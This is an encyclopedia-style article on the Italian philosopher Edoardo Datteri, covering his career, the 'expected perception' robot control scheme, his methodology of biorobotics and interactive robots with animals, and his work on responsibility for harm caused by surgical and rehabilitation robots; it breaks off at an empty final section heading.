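# Edoardo Datteri, philosopher of science and robotics at Milano-Bicocca

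## Education, posts and teaching

Edoardo Datteri is an Italian philosopher of science who studies what researchers can learn about animals and people by experimenting with robots. He is full professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Milano-Bicocca, where he directs the RobotiCSS Lab, a robotics laboratory for the cognitive and social sciences.

Philosophers of science examine how scientists reason, including what makes something an explanation, how much a model must share with the thing it models, and when a failed prediction is reason to reject a theory rather than just check the equipment. Datteri describes his main work as reconstructing the methods of researchers who use robots to study behaviour and cognition, and analysing whether those methods are valid. Earlier, he also wrote on the structure of explanations in neuroscience and on the ethics of robots.

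Most of the methods Datteri analyses belong to biorobotics, by which he means research that experiments with robots to test or develop theories about living systems. Suppose a biologist thinks that an ant finds its way home by keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has walked. She can program a small wheeled robot to keep the same total, then see whether it gets home and whether it goes astray where ants do. Many engineers instead borrow from animals to build better machines, and Datteri's own first papers lean towards that approach. He traces the idea of robots as scientific models back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, and to the early decades of artificial intelligence.

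### Pisa and the "expected perception" scheme

Most of the dates below come from Datteri's curriculum vitae of March 2025. He graduated in philosophy from the University of Pisa on 8 July 2002, with full marks and honours. The title of his thesis translates as "Expected perception: anticipation and models of action in real time". In the same year he became a research collaborator at the ARTS Lab (Advanced Robotics Technology and Systems) of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, another university in Pisa, a post he held until 2005. In September 2001, while still a student, he had co-written a conference paper on personal robots with two roboticists from the lab, Cecilia Laschi and Paolo Dario, who also co-wrote nearly everything he published while working there.

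In this job he worked on the methodology of neuroscience and biorobotics, and helped implement and evaluate models of hand-eye coordination on humanoid robots. He also contributed to several European projects, including PALOMA, on how a robot might learn to handle objects, and NEUROBOTICS, for which he co-wrote reports on ethical and social issues in 2004.

Datteri's philosophy thesis was more or less applied in a robot arm. In October 2002, three months after graduating, he and five colleagues presented a poster on expected perception at a workshop in Lausanne. Two conference papers followed in 2003.

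In *Expected perception*, a paper for the IROS robotics conference in Las Vegas, Datteri, Teti and colleagues (2003) addressed the delay in robots that steer purely by feedback. Such a robot takes in an image, works out what is in it, computes a movement and moves, then takes in another image. Processing images is slow, so a correction may arrive after the arm has moved on. They cited neuroscientific findings that anticipating a sensation can shorten such delays, and proposed making a robot anticipate sensations too.

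Before each new image arrives, the control system computes what it should look like, called the expected perception, and then compares this with the real image. *Expected perception in robots* (Datteri, Teti and colleagues, 2003), the companion paper for the ICAR conference, lists the inputs to this computation: earlier perceptions, the commands on their way to the motors, proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joint positions), and internal models of the robot and its surroundings. An internal model is a stored description of how something behaves, such as how far a camera's view shifts when a given joint turns.

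*Correcting for Changes* (Cauli, Falotico and colleagues, 2016), a later study that builds on the scheme, describes how the system responds to a prediction error. If the error is small, the system may ignore the new input and continue the movement it had planned. If the error is large, it analyses the input properly and computes a correction through ordinary feedback. The system needs less computation when nothing surprising happens, because checking an image against a forecast takes less work than interpreting it from scratch.

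A robot whose forecasts keep failing has to compute both the forecast and the full analysis, so the scheme should help only where the surroundings are fairly predictable. The 2003 papers already limited the claimed benefit to "partially structured environments", and they reported a first application to the visual control of a human-like arm with eight degrees of freedom (eight independent ways of moving).

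A year later, Datteri, Asuni and colleagues (2004) tested this limitation directly in *Experimental analysis of the conditions of applicability of a robot sensorimotor coordination*. They used an eight-degree-of-freedom arm called Dexter and a colour camera, and had the arm push something along a path in a real environment. They compared the predictive scheme with a feedback-based control system under the same conditions. They scored each system on a combination of how far the arm strayed from its intended path and how much computing the system needed, and they varied how predictable the environment was from trial to trial. They reported that the results supported the predictive scheme and helped identify the conditions in which it applies. The comparison makes this result more useful than a single demonstration that the arm works, because it shows whether prediction helped.

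Japanese bodies also funded a project on this idea, called ExPer (Expected Perception), which Dario began coordinating in September 2003. The project was inspired by themes in Datteri's degree thesis. Datteri helped to write the proposal and then worked on the theory and the implementation. He is also one of ten inventors on a patent that he lists as Japanese patent 2006-204945, "Grasping of objects with monitoring of successful grasp by prediction". A robot hand that has closed properly on a cup should register certain pressures, so a mismatch between the predicted and actual touch signals is a sign that the grasp has failed.

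Others developed the scheme further after Datteri had moved on. In *An Expected Perception Architecture using Visual 3D Reconstruction for a Humanoid Robot*, presented at IROS in September 2011, Moutinho, Cauli and colleagues (2012) called it one of the first robotic implementations of sensorimotor coordination with internal models. They used it on the head of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to keep a three-dimensional map of its surroundings up to date with little computation. A small neural network learned to compute the position of the left camera from three neck angles, and the system used that position and the existing depth map to predict the next camera image. It then subtracted the predicted image from the real one, pixel by pixel, and recalculated depth only where the two differed.

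Tiny misalignments produced errors along every edge in the picture, whether or not anything had changed. To correct for this, Moutinho and colleagues multiplied each pixel's error E by exp(−0.1 C²), where C is a running record of past error at the same spot, so a pixel that is always wrong soon contributes almost nothing. In their trial, the head moved at random while a person's hand came into view, and after this correction the hand stood out clearly from the background.

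In that trial, an object that moves by itself shows up as a failed prediction, which helps with detecting a hand but not with catching a ball. Cauli and colleagues therefore added a forecast of the target's own motion and had a full iCub reach for a moving object. Their controller needed less computation and energy than a standard one, but its tracking error was slightly larger. Laschi, one of the scheme's originators, co-authored both later papers, so they are more extensions of the original work than independent trials. Still, their results suggest that the engineering idea was sound.

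Datteri received his doctorate in philosophy from Pisa on 28 June 2006, with a thesis entitled "Biorobotics and scientific method". The thesis dealt with methodological questions of the kind raised by a robot he built with colleagues. They based the robot on a hypothesis from neuroscience that expectation makes human perception and action faster and more accurate. A good performance by the robot shows that prediction can help a machine with eight joints and a camera, but a conclusion about the human brain requires further premises about how closely the robot's workings resemble the brain's and what else might explain the result.

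### Tamburrini and Naples

Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2003 papers, became Datteri's most frequent collaborator in these years. According to Nexa, a Turin research centre on the internet and society where he is a fellow, Tamburrini took his doctorate at Columbia University in 1987 and has retired from the chair of philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. ISODARCO, an Italian school on disarmament, lists the methodology of robotics, artificial intelligence and the cognitive neurosciences among his main interests, a focus very close to Datteri's.

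Datteri and Tamburrini had been publishing together since their 2001 paper on personal robots. In 2004 Datteri had a contract to support Tamburrini's course at Pisa on the epistemology of communication. Tamburrini also led the Pisa unit of a national research project, approved that year, on computational models, experiment and explanation in cognitive neuroscience. Datteri joined the unit, which studied the modelling of sensorimotor coordination in biorobotics.

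Datteri continued to work on the same subject in Naples, where he held a research fellowship in the Department of Physical Sciences at Federico II from 2005 to 2007 while finishing his philosophy doctorate in Pisa. Tamburrini was also at Naples by then, and Datteri helped him run ETHICBOTS, a European project on the ethics of robots. Their joint papers on the method of biorobotics, including a 2007 article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, come from this period.

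### Milano-Bicocca

Datteri moved to Milano-Bicocca in 2007 and has worked there since, for a long time in temporary posts. Until 2013 he was in the Department of Human Sciences for Education, first as a collaborator and then on a series of fellowships. He worked there on the philosophy of cognitive science and on educational robotics (teaching in which pupils build, program or study robots). From 2013 to 2016 he held further fellowships at the university's centre for the quality of life in the information society, where he worked on the philosophy of cognitive science and neuroscience. He then returned to the education department in a fixed-term research post.

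Italian academics need a national qualification before a university can appoint them to a chair. Datteri qualified for an associate chair in December 2013 but did not take one up until 1 October 2019. It was his first permanent post in Milan, twelve years after he arrived there. He qualified for a full chair in November 2020 and became full professor just over a year later, on 31 December 2021.

Datteri works in an education department, which has shaped his research. Much of his later work involves children and teachers, and he says that he has fun, and learns a lot about science, coordinating empirical studies in the laboratory. He is also principal investigator of RiLS (Robots in the Life Sciences), a project under the Italian Science Fund that the University of Milano-Bicocca lists from 2025.

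### Textbooks and courses

Datteri has written three books, all introductory and in Italian. The first, *La natura e i suoi modelli* (Nature and its models, 2011), is a general introduction to the philosophy of science that he wrote with fellow philosopher Federico Laudisa. A model in this sense is a set of equations, a diagram, a computer program, a robot or any other stand-in that scientists use to study some part of the world. The two continued to write together until 2015, mostly about laws, prediction and simulation in neuroscience.

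*Filosofia delle scienze cognitive* (Philosophy of the cognitive sciences, 2012) is narrower, covering explanation, prediction and simulation in the sciences of the mind. Explaining a behaviour means showing what produces it, while simulating it means reproducing it in a program or a machine. A simulation may not explain the behaviour, since a program might predict quite accurately which words a person will forget from a list without working anything like human memory. Researchers who use robots to learn about animals face the same problem. The third book, *Che cos'è la scienza cognitiva?* (What is cognitive science?, 2017), introduces cognitive science, in which psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists, computer scientists and philosophers study the mind together.

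At Milano-Bicocca, Datteri has taught Educational Robotics to master's students in education since 2016–17 and Logic to undergraduates in intercultural communication since 2019–20. In 2020–21 he took on "Scientific method: the fundamental concepts", an interdisciplinary course for doctoral students from across the university. He also teaches on a master's programme in science communication, and in 2023–24 he taught a module in philosophy of science at the University of Bergamo.

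Before he had a permanent post, Datteri taught for several universities. His earliest listed course, for the University of Pisa in 2001, covered HTML and building websites. Two later teaching jobs were closer to his research. Between 2009 and 2011 he taught part of Viola Schiaffonati's course on philosophical issues in computer science at the Politecnico di Milano. Schiaffonati later co-wrote two papers with him on simulation in robotics, in 2019 and 2023. In 2013 he gave a series of lectures on the methodological foundations of biorobotics in Roberto Cordeschi's philosophy of science course at La Sapienza in Rome.

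### Learned societies

Datteri joined the board of the Italian Society for Logic and Philosophy of Science (SILFS) in 2017 and served two three-year terms. In 2022 the Italian Association for Cognitive Sciences (AISC) gave him its Vittorio Girotto prize for best paper. He joined the AISC board in 2023, and the University of Milano-Bicocca lists him as the association's president in 2026.

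## Robots as instruments for studying living things

Robots have motors instead of muscles and wires instead of nerves. In *The methods of biorobotics*, a short conference paper from 2021, Datteri grants that one may reasonably doubt whether a machine so different from an animal in structure and material can help explain how the animal works. He thinks it can, but only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, which are background claims that must hold before an experimental result can count for or against a hypothesis. In much of his writing on biorobotics, he tries to identify those assumptions.

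*Interactive biorobotics* (Datteri, 2020) recounts how a light-seeking robot implemented the biologist Jacques Loeb's theory of how moths steer towards light in 1912, and how Loeb later took its behaviour as support for the theory. In a 2005 article, Datteri and Tamburrini used cybernetics to justify such comparisons between robots and animals. Cybernetic explanations describe a mechanism (the parts of a system and their organised activity, which together produce a behaviour) only in outline, and the same outline can fit systems made of very different materials. A thermostat and a mammal both keep a temperature steady by detecting how far it has drifted and acting to reduce the gap, though the thermostat uses a switch and the mammal sweats or shivers. If a hypothesis concerns only this organisation, the difference in material is not in itself an objection to the comparison.

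However, an outline is not enough to build a robot that swims or walks. Engineers have to add a great deal that is not in the hypothesis, and any of it could affect the result.

### The robot lobster

Lobsters can follow a chemical trail through turbulent water to its source. Turbulence breaks the trail into patches, so to measure the average concentration at each spot, an animal would have to wait there while the patches drifted by. Lobsters are too fast to be using that method, according to Grasso, Consi and colleagues (2000) in *Biomimetic robot lobster performs chemo-orientation in turbulence*. To look for a quicker method, the researchers built RoboLobster, an underwater robot with two sensors set apart. The simplest rule for using two sensors is to turn towards the side that is detecting more of the chemical.

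In the experimental pool the robot often missed the source, and Grasso and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was too simplistic. Call the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A1 to An. The reasoning then runs:

- If H and A1, A2, … An are all true, the robot finds the source about as reliably as a lobster does.
- The robot does not.
- Therefore at least one of H, A1, A2, … An is false.

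This inference is valid, but it doesn't show whether H or one of the other assumptions is false. Rejecting H requires separate grounds for believing each of the others. In *Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms*, Datteri and Tamburrini (2007) trace where these assumptions enter, from the design of the robot to the running of the test. The lobster case gives a fair idea of the trouble each can cause.

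Researchers must first translate a description of the animal's mechanism into a description of the robot's. An early RoboLobster could not smell. Its conductivity sensors measured salinity, and MIT News reported that it steered towards a source of salt water in a freshwater tank. Substituting salinity for smell is harmless if the hypothesis requires only that one side register more than the other, but it would matter a good deal if lobsters also relied on distinguishing between chemicals.

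Datteri and Tamburrini then separate the features of a robot that carry "a modeling weight" from implementation details, on which the theory places no constraint. In RoboLobster, the distance between the sensors plausibly carries weight, since a robot with its sensors a metre apart would not test a hypothesis about lobsters. The shape of the hull is an implementation detail, but such details can still ruin an experiment. For example, a hull that churned up the water would break up the trail the sensors were meant to follow.

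Calibration experiments test the robot alone, before the real test. An engineer might hold both sensors in the same solution to see whether they give the same reading. If the left one reads low, the robot will veer right because of a fault unrelated to lobsters. After calibration, the experimenters must watch the environment for disturbing factors, such as salt left in the tank from an earlier run. Datteri and Tamburrini point out that these factors can affect either kind of feature, so monitoring only the parts that represent something in the animal is not enough.

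Datteri's handbook chapter *Biorobotics* (2017) lists the choice of criteria for comparing animal and robot among the main problems of the method. A robot that reaches the source half the time has failed only if lobsters do better under similar conditions. RoboLobster's builders planned to make this comparison possible by running the robot in the tanks where lobsters had already been tested.

If all of these assumptions hold, the failure counts against H, which is only the claim that this rule is enough to account for the lobster's performance. Lobsters might still compare their two sides and do something else as well, so "too simplistic" is about as strong a verdict as the experiment supports.

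A robot's success in matching an animal's behaviour is less conclusive than a failure. Datteri's example is a robot cricket, built by Reeve and colleagues in 2005, which located sounds about as well as real crickets do. Its builders took this as support for their model, but a different mechanism might have worked equally well. In *Bio-robotic experiments and scientific method*, Datteri and Tamburrini (2006) therefore treat corroboration and falsification separately. They add that a robot may also lead its builders to facts they were not looking for.

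Barbara Webb, who builds robot models of insects, had made the case for the method a few years earlier. She argued that a robot tests a proposed control system in a real environment, which is hard to simulate. Thomas Consi of the RoboLobster team made a similar point to MIT News, calling the robot "one step better" than a computer model because it receives real-world stimuli. Webb (2000) adds, in *What does robotics offer animal behavior*, that building a robot forces the theorist to specify the mechanism completely. A verbal theory of how crickets find each other, by contrast, can stay vague about how the ears influence the legs.

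Webb conceded that some work drew unjustified conclusions from robots that were inevitably inaccurate and had undergone only limited evaluation. In *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, Webb (2001) raised more general doubts, including whether anyone can ever validate a model and whether models teach us anything new. She responded with a framework for comparing biological models along several dimensions.

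Datteri and Tamburrini are close to Webb on most of this, and in a footnote to *Biorobotic Experiments for the Discovery of Biological Mechanisms* they thank her for her criticisms of a draft. But their distinction between modelling features and details shows a drawback of the completeness she values. Each time the engineer fills a gap in the biologist's theory to get the robot moving, the addition becomes another possible cause to rule out when the robot fails.

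### From simulating animals to stimulating them

RoboLobster took the place of a lobster, so no live lobster had to be in the water with it. In his papers from 2020 onwards, Datteri turned to experiments in which a robot acts on a live animal, which he calls interactive biorobotics. The robot stimulates a living system instead of simulating one, and the experimenter draws conclusions from the animal's behaviour.

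One of his main cases is an experiment on cockroaches that Halloy and colleagues published in 2007. They put groups of the insects in a circular arena with two shelters, which were plastic discs hung above the floor and covered with red filters. Cockroaches in this setting tend to gather under one of the two. To find out how individual preferences affect the group's choice, the researchers replaced some of the insects with InsBots, small robots of about the same size that carried the scent of male cockroaches. The InsBots wandered at random and rested longer under a shelter if it was dark or crowded.

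With two equally dark shelters, groups of twelve cockroaches and four robots clearly chose one shelter in 28 of 30 trials, much as cockroaches do by themselves. Halloy and colleagues then made one shelter darker. Groups of sixteen cockroaches chose a single shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and 73% of those choices were for the darker one. When the four robots in a mixed group were programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, the group chose it in 61% of trials, compared with 27% without robots. In other trials, the cockroaches drew the robots to the darker shelter. A minority with an unusual preference could therefore change the group's choice, though far from always.

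It would be hard to make four living cockroaches prefer light, and interfering with live animals can be ethically questionable. Datteri also considers computer animations, which some biologists use to study how animals choose mates. These offer only two-dimensional visual stimuli, and an animated cockroach cannot crawl under a shelter.

### Proximal and distal hypotheses

Researchers can draw different kinds of conclusions from an experiment in which animals interact with a robot. In *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics* (2020), Datteri distinguishes proximal hypotheses, about how animals interact with the robot, from distal ones, about how animals interact with each other.

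Datteri classes a 2016 study of zebrafish by Ruberto and colleagues as proximal. They put a single fish in a tank with a replica on the far side of a transparent panel, and varied how the replica looked and moved. The fish was drawn to the replica only when it looked realistic and moved in three dimensions. Their conclusion was about how zebrafish respond to a replica, though they were presumably interested in how zebrafish form groups.

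In a 2014 study of starlings, Butler and Fernández-Juricic covered two robots in the skins of dead birds and placed one near a live starling. Nearby was an empty compartment behind a barrier with windows. The robot faced either the live bird or the empty compartment. The live bird was significantly more likely to look through a window into the compartment when the robot was facing the compartment. They concluded that starlings recognise where other starlings are directing their attention.

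The experiment itself supports a regularity of this form:

*robot starling gazes at a point → live starling looks at that point*

The published conclusion has another:

*live starling gazes at a point → another live starling looks at that point*

To get from the first to the second, Butler and Fernández-Juricic need the robot's behaviour to match that of a real starling looking at something. This is complicated because starlings have eyes on the sides of their heads. Which head position counts as gazing at a window depends on theories about the bird's field of vision and how light-sensitive cells are spread across its retinas. If those theories are wrong, the robot may have been doing something that no starling does when it looks through a window.

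They also need the robot's other features to make no difference. A robot in a starling's skin may still lack the sounds and smells of a living bird, and these might change how a neighbour reacts. Datteri gives the example of Polverino and colleagues, who dealt with such a problem in a study of golden shiners, a small schooling fish. The rods that held and moved their robotic fish stirred up the water in the upper part of the tunnel. A live fish there might have been reacting to the swirl, so the team discarded the distance data from that part.

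The need to rule out such disturbances also explains why researchers work so hard to make the robots lifelike. Datteri thinks the resemblance matters because it leaves fewer differences to explain away when researchers generalise from robots to animals. He denies that a robot must resemble a fish to influence fish, since an object that is nothing like a fish can influence them very effectively by scaring them off.

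Proximal studies need assumptions too. A result from one laboratory may depend on the temperature of the water or the condition of the animals. Datteri therefore suggests that researchers name the "privileged context" in which they expect a conclusion to hold. Scientists who write that starlings follow each other's gaze don't mean to include starlings at −20°C, but they often leave such limits unstated. Naming the context seems the easiest of his recommendations to adopt, since it requires no new experiment. He offers his tests only as questions for evaluating a study, and does not say that the starling study fails them.

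### Creating phenomena

In *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics*, Datteri (2021) argues that experiments with interactive robots do not by themselves help researchers to understand social behaviour, although many in the field say that the robots do. He adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a good explanation of it. Researchers must identify a phenomenon, whether a single event or a regularity, before they can explain it. Butler and Fernández-Juricic established a regularity in where starlings look only at the end of their research, and it still needs explaining.

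Datteri describes this as the creation of phenomena, a term from the philosopher Ian Hacking. When a current passes through gold leaf in a magnetic field, a voltage appears at right angles to both. For Hacking, Edwin Hall created this effect, in the sense that it did not appear in that form until somebody arranged the conditions for it. Hall could not have produced just any effect he liked, because whether an arrangement yields a stable result depends on nature.

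An anonymous reviewer objected that any experiment that tests a hypothesis contributes to explanation. Datteri replies that a hypothesis can describe a bare regularity, in which one thing follows another, without explaining why. He allows that later studies may use the regularity to explain what a particular starling did.

The reply works better for the starlings than for the cockroaches, which Datteri also counts among his cases. Biologists already knew that cockroaches gather under one shelter, and Halloy and colleagues set out to find which features of individuals influence the choice. This looks very much like trying to explain a known phenomenon. Datteri could say that they identified a factor without showing how it works inside a cockroach, but that will not satisfy somebody who thinks that citing a cause is already a partial explanation. He acknowledges that his conclusion relies on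 a particular sense of "explain".

He also proposes using the older kind of robot to look for an explanation of the new phenomenon. Romano and colleagues found in 2020 that old locusts jumped away from a robotic lizard earlier than young ones did, and at a greater distance. They suggested that old locusts might decide faster to make up for slower muscles. To test this, one could build a robotic locust with that mechanism, confront it with the robotic lizard and compare its timing with that of the real insects. Datteri calls this the simulation-interactive method, and does not claim it is practical in every case. It would have all the difficulties of RoboLobster, including the possibility that another mechanism would produce the same jumps.

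### Science or technoscience

One may wonder whether an experiment that shows only how fish respond to a machine belongs to biology. In *Is biorobotics science?* (2022), Tamborini and Datteri address this question using the concept of technoscience, which philosophers and historians apply to research in which science and technology are inseparable. They count research as technoscientific if its object is a technological artefact or something that artefacts significantly influence. Biorobotics therefore includes both technoscience, in studies that support proximal hypotheses, and science, in studies that support distal ones.

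They do not use "technoscience" as an insult. They assume that both kinds of study can be equally sound, and they think that learning how animals respond to robots is worthwhile in itself, particularly as robots become more common.

Tamborini and Datteri acknowledge that if "artefact" covers every instrument, nearly all science becomes technoscience, since instruments always shape the conditions in which scientists observe nature. They partly avoid this problem by counting only robots. They also admit that "significantly" is vague, and claim only to identify studies at the two ends of a spectrum. A referee doubted that distal studies of animals should count as biorobotics, since their conclusions are about animals that no robot is influencing. Tamborini and Datteri reply that using a robot as an experimental tool is enough, whatever the conclusion is about.

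Their criterion classifies a study by the hypothesis it validly supports, which has an odd consequence they do not discuss. The starling experiment is science only if the inference from robots to live birds is justified. If someone showed that the birds were reacting to the robot's silence, the experiment would become technoscience, even though nothing about how Butler and Fernández-Juricic carried it out would have changed. The label is therefore a poor guide to researchers' aims and is more useful as a reminder of the limits of their evidence.

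### Surrogative stimulation

Philosophers usually think of a scientific model as something to reason with. An engineer, for example, studies a scale model of a harbour to draw conclusions about the harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* entry calls this surrogative reasoning, a term it takes from Chris Swoyer, and treats it as something any theory of scientific representation must account for. The robotic starling is a model of a starling, but researchers use it to get a reaction from another bird, not to find out what starlings do by studying the robot itself.

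Datteri (2025), in *Models for Surrogative Stimulation*, names this use "surrogative stimulation" and gives a general account of it. Researchers use a model to stimulate a "focal system" to learn how that system would respond to whatever the model represents. He argues that the model is adequate for this purpose if the stimuli it provides are similar to those the real thing would provide, and he tentatively defines "stimulus similarity".

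The more important claim is that similarity of this kind depends on how the focal system works, not just on the modeller's interests. A person would hardly mistake an InsBot for a cockroach, but cockroaches respond to its scent as they would to another cockroach's. Conversely, a replica that looks perfect to a person might look wrong to a bird, which sees differently.

To choose the right stimuli, the experimenter must already know a good deal about how the animal perceives others of its kind, which may be part of what she hoped to learn. She can still proceed by starting from what physiologists know about eyes and ears and revising the robot as she goes. The same difficulty arises when the focal system is a person, and Datteri takes some of his examples from social robotics. A psychologist who uses a humanoid robot to study how people follow each other's gaze would have to show that the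 robot's eye movements affect people as a human's would.

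## Who answers for harm done by a robot

More than a decade before he turned to interactive biorobotics, Datteri was writing about who should answer for injuries caused by robots. He treated this largely as a question about what people can know about a machine and its effects.

### ETHICBOTS

Much of this work grew out of ETHICBOTS, which Tamburrini coordinated from Naples. In *Automi e persone*, an Italian introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics, Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini call it the first European project on robot ethics. It began in 2005, but sources differ on when it ended. Datteri's curriculum vitae gives November 2007, while Capurro (2011), a philosopher who took part, gives 2008 in his survey *The Quest for Roboethics*. The project's policy recommendations are dated 2008, which may explain the difference.

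CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists nine partner institutions for the project, in Italy, Germany, Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom. They set out to identify ethical issues in the "integration" of human beings with artificial entities, including dealings with software agents and everyday robots, and bionic devices that enter the body. The issues included human identity and integrity, discrimination, the accountability of autonomous systems, and responsibility for military uses that researchers may not have intended. According to CORDIS, the partners wanted to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding responsible research. *ETHICBOTS*, Tamburrini's (2005) record of the project, lists case studies as the means of analysis, and Datteri later used the same approach.

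Datteri helped Tamburrini with the project's administration and research. The two edited its second report, on a method for identifying and analysing ethical issues in technology, and Datteri was one of the report's twelve authors. He also co-wrote the first report, on the state of the technology, and designed and programmed the project's public website. He later co-wrote a set of recommendations to European Union policymakers, *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008).

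After the project, Datteri concentrated on medicine. In *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics*, Datteri and Tamburrini (2009) surveyed robots for surgery, diagnosis, rehabilitation, prosthetics and the care of disabled and elderly people. They grouped the ethical problems under the protection of physical and mental integrity, autonomy, responsibility, and fair access to medical resources. These can conflict. For example, a robot that lets one therapist treat more patients may widen access, but this isn't worthwhile if the treatment is worse. Datteri's next papers dealt mainly with responsibility, though the quality of treatment was also central to them.

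### Two kinds of responsibility

Datteri's main paper on ethics appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, online in 2011 and in print in 2013. In it he distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which concerns who must answer for a harm that has already happened, from prospective responsibility, which for him concerns whether it is ethically acceptable to deploy a given robot for a given task.

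Datteri distinguishes the second question from the question of who will be legally liable if something goes wrong later, but allows that the two may be connected. For instance, one might find a surgical robot acceptable only if the law guarantees compensation to anyone it injures.

Datteri argues that existing concepts and laws can settle most questions of retrospective responsibility for injuries caused by robots, and that many questions of prospective responsibility are familiar engineering problems "in disguise". However, he argues that new and difficult ethical questions arise when a robot causes harm while working normally.

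### Injuries in robotic surgery

For the first claim, Datteri's example is the Da Vinci, a surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a set of controls, and the robot's arms reproduce those movements with instruments inside the patient. He takes his cases of injury from medical journals and the press. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- The surgeon directs the robot's movements, so the robot does not decide where to cut.
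- If the robot injures a patient, then either it malfunctioned or somebody used it badly.
- The law already has rules for both, including rules on defective products, poor maintenance, negligence and inadequate training.
- Most of these cases therefore require no new idea of responsibility.

A robot under a surgeon's remote control can still malfunction. Datteri points out that a loose bolt in a joint or a programming error can stop the robot's movements from matching the surgeon's. Such faults were uncommon but not negligible in the Da Vinci's early years. He cites a 2007 study by Borden and colleagues, which found that malfunctions prevented the robot from completing 9 of 350 planned prostate operations. In six of the nine, staff found the fault before the patient was under anaesthetic.

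Poor training is harder to identify, because a surgeon may have followed the hospital's rules and still have had too little practice. Datteri discusses simulators as a partial remedy, and notes that a good one has to reproduce the physical properties of a patient's organs as well as the movements of the robot. A few were on sale when he wrote, and he thought they might reduce the hours surgeons needed to become skilled.

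The second premise needs some qualification. Patients can suffer complications even when the surgeon is competent and the equipment sound. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, but the same problem arises in surgery without a robot. Causation can also be hard to prove. Blaming a loose bolt requires showing that the patient would have been unharmed if somebody had tightened it, and the manufacturer may hold most of the relevant data. Datteri leaves the general problem of causation aside, but suggests that the philosopher James Woodward's theory, which explains causes in terms of what would change under an intervention, may help.

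None of this seriously weakens the first claim as applied to the Da Vinci, but the claim depends heavily on the first premise. If a robot plans and makes some of the cuts itself, the surgeon, the support staff and the manufacturer share control of the operation, and it becomes harder to say whose mistake caused an injury.

### Engineering problems in disguise

Suppose hospital staff are deciding whether it is acceptable to use a robot arm near patients it could strike. This is an ethical question, but much of the answer depends on how hard the arm can push, how quickly it stops and how reliably it detects a fault. Roboticists work on these things anyway, and Datteri concludes that such cases raise no particularly novel ethical issues.

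Datteri is right that a philosopher adds little by announcing that robots ought to be safe. But an engineer's estimate that a robotic arm will injure one patient in a hundred thousand does not settle whether that risk is acceptable, or whether the patients who bear it are the ones who benefit. People have long faced the same problem with drugs and cars, which supports Datteri's claim that the issues are not new more than it supports the idea that they are only engineering issues.

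### Harm from a robot that works normally

Datteri had already used his third claim as the title of a 2010 article in an Italian law and computing journal, "Danni senza anomalie" (Harm without anomalies). His example is the Lokomat, a machine for people relearning to walk after a stroke or spinal injury. The patient hangs in a harness over a treadmill while a motorised frame strapped to the legs moves the hips and knees through a walking pattern.

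Datteri is concerned with the harm a Lokomat could do while working exactly as its programmers intended. If it broke down and hurt someone, that would be a case like the Da Vinci's. Over weeks of training, the movements the robot imposes may affect how the patient's nervous system recovers. If the therapy is badly designed, the patient may end up walking less well than he could have, even though an engineer inspecting the machine would find no fault.

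Datteri relies on several studies of the Lokomat. In 2005, Hidler and Wall recorded leg muscle activity in healthy people walking on a treadmill with and without the device. In the robot, thigh and buttock muscles were more active while the leg swung forward, and the muscles that move the ankle were less active through most of the step. Hidler and Wall attributed the changes to the way the device restricted the legs and pelvis.

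This shows that the robot changes how people walk while they are in it, which is not yet evidence of harm. Datteri reports that Hidler and Wall themselves say restricting a patient's movements may help early in rehabilitation, because someone with a neurological injury can easily be overwhelmed by having to control everything at once.

Two randomised trials compared the results of treatment:

| Trial | Patients | Training | Result |
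|---|---|---|---|
| Hornby and colleagues, 2008 | 48 people with long-standing effects of stroke who could already walk | 12 half-hour sessions, with the robot or with one therapist helping by hand | Walking speed improved more with the therapist |
| Hidler and colleagues, 2009 | 63 people less than six months after a stroke, walking at 0.1 to 0.6 metres per second | 24 one-hour sessions, with the Lokomat or with conventional gait training | Walking speed and distance improved more with conventional training |

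A difference in method may explain Hornby's result. The therapist gave only as much help as the patient needed, while the robot guided the legs throughout. Datteri mentions some evidence that when patients take an active part in rehabilitation, the brain areas that control the affected muscles grow as they recover. A patient whose legs are moved by a robot might miss some of this benefit, although neither trial tested that explanation directly.

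Datteri criticizes the therapies, not the Lokomat itself. He describes it as a flexible, fully programmable machine that might, with better programs, match or outperform a human therapist. He quotes Hidler and colleagues as saying that such robots are meant to complement therapists, but thinks it reasonable to believe that cutting health care costs is a main motive for research in medical robotics. If hospitals do replace therapists with robots, the comparison in these trials becomes the one that matters to patients.

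Later evidence is more favourable to the machines. A 2020 Cochrane review by Mehrholz and colleagues pooled 62 trials of robotic and other electromechanical gait training after stroke, with 2,440 participants. Patients who combined a device with physiotherapy had about twice the odds of walking independently afterwards as patients who trained without one. Those in the first three months after a stroke, and those who could not walk, seemed to benefit most.

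This is compatible with the trials Datteri cites, since their patients could already walk. A device may be very useful to someone who cannot yet stand, but a poor substitute for a therapist a few months later. In a 2010 review that Datteri also cites, Swinnen and colleagues found no evidence that robots improved walking after spinal cord injury more than other kinds of training did.

The newer results weaken any general suspicion of the Lokomat, but they support Datteri's point about prediction. Clinical trials were needed to find out who would benefit, because checking that the motors moved as programmed could not show this. A good theory of how the nervous system recovers would help in choosing beforehand which movements to program. Deciding whether to deploy a robot therefore depends on background assumptions about patients as well as machines, much as a biorobotic experiment depends on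 auxiliary assumptions about animals.

"Harm" may be too strong a word here, because the patients in the robot groups did not leave the trials injured. The evidence shows only that they improved less than other patients did. Whether this counts as harm depends on what care they would otherwise have received. A less effective robot is a loss for a patient who could have trained with a therapist, but probably a gain for one who would have had no gait training.

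The case also complicates the separation between the two kinds of responsibility. A trial can show that one group did better on average, but not how fast a particular patient would have walked if a therapist had trained him. Even if the robot had harmed him, he would find it very hard to prove. This makes the decision to deploy the robot more important, because there may be little chance of a remedy afterwards.

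### Learning robots and the responsibility gap

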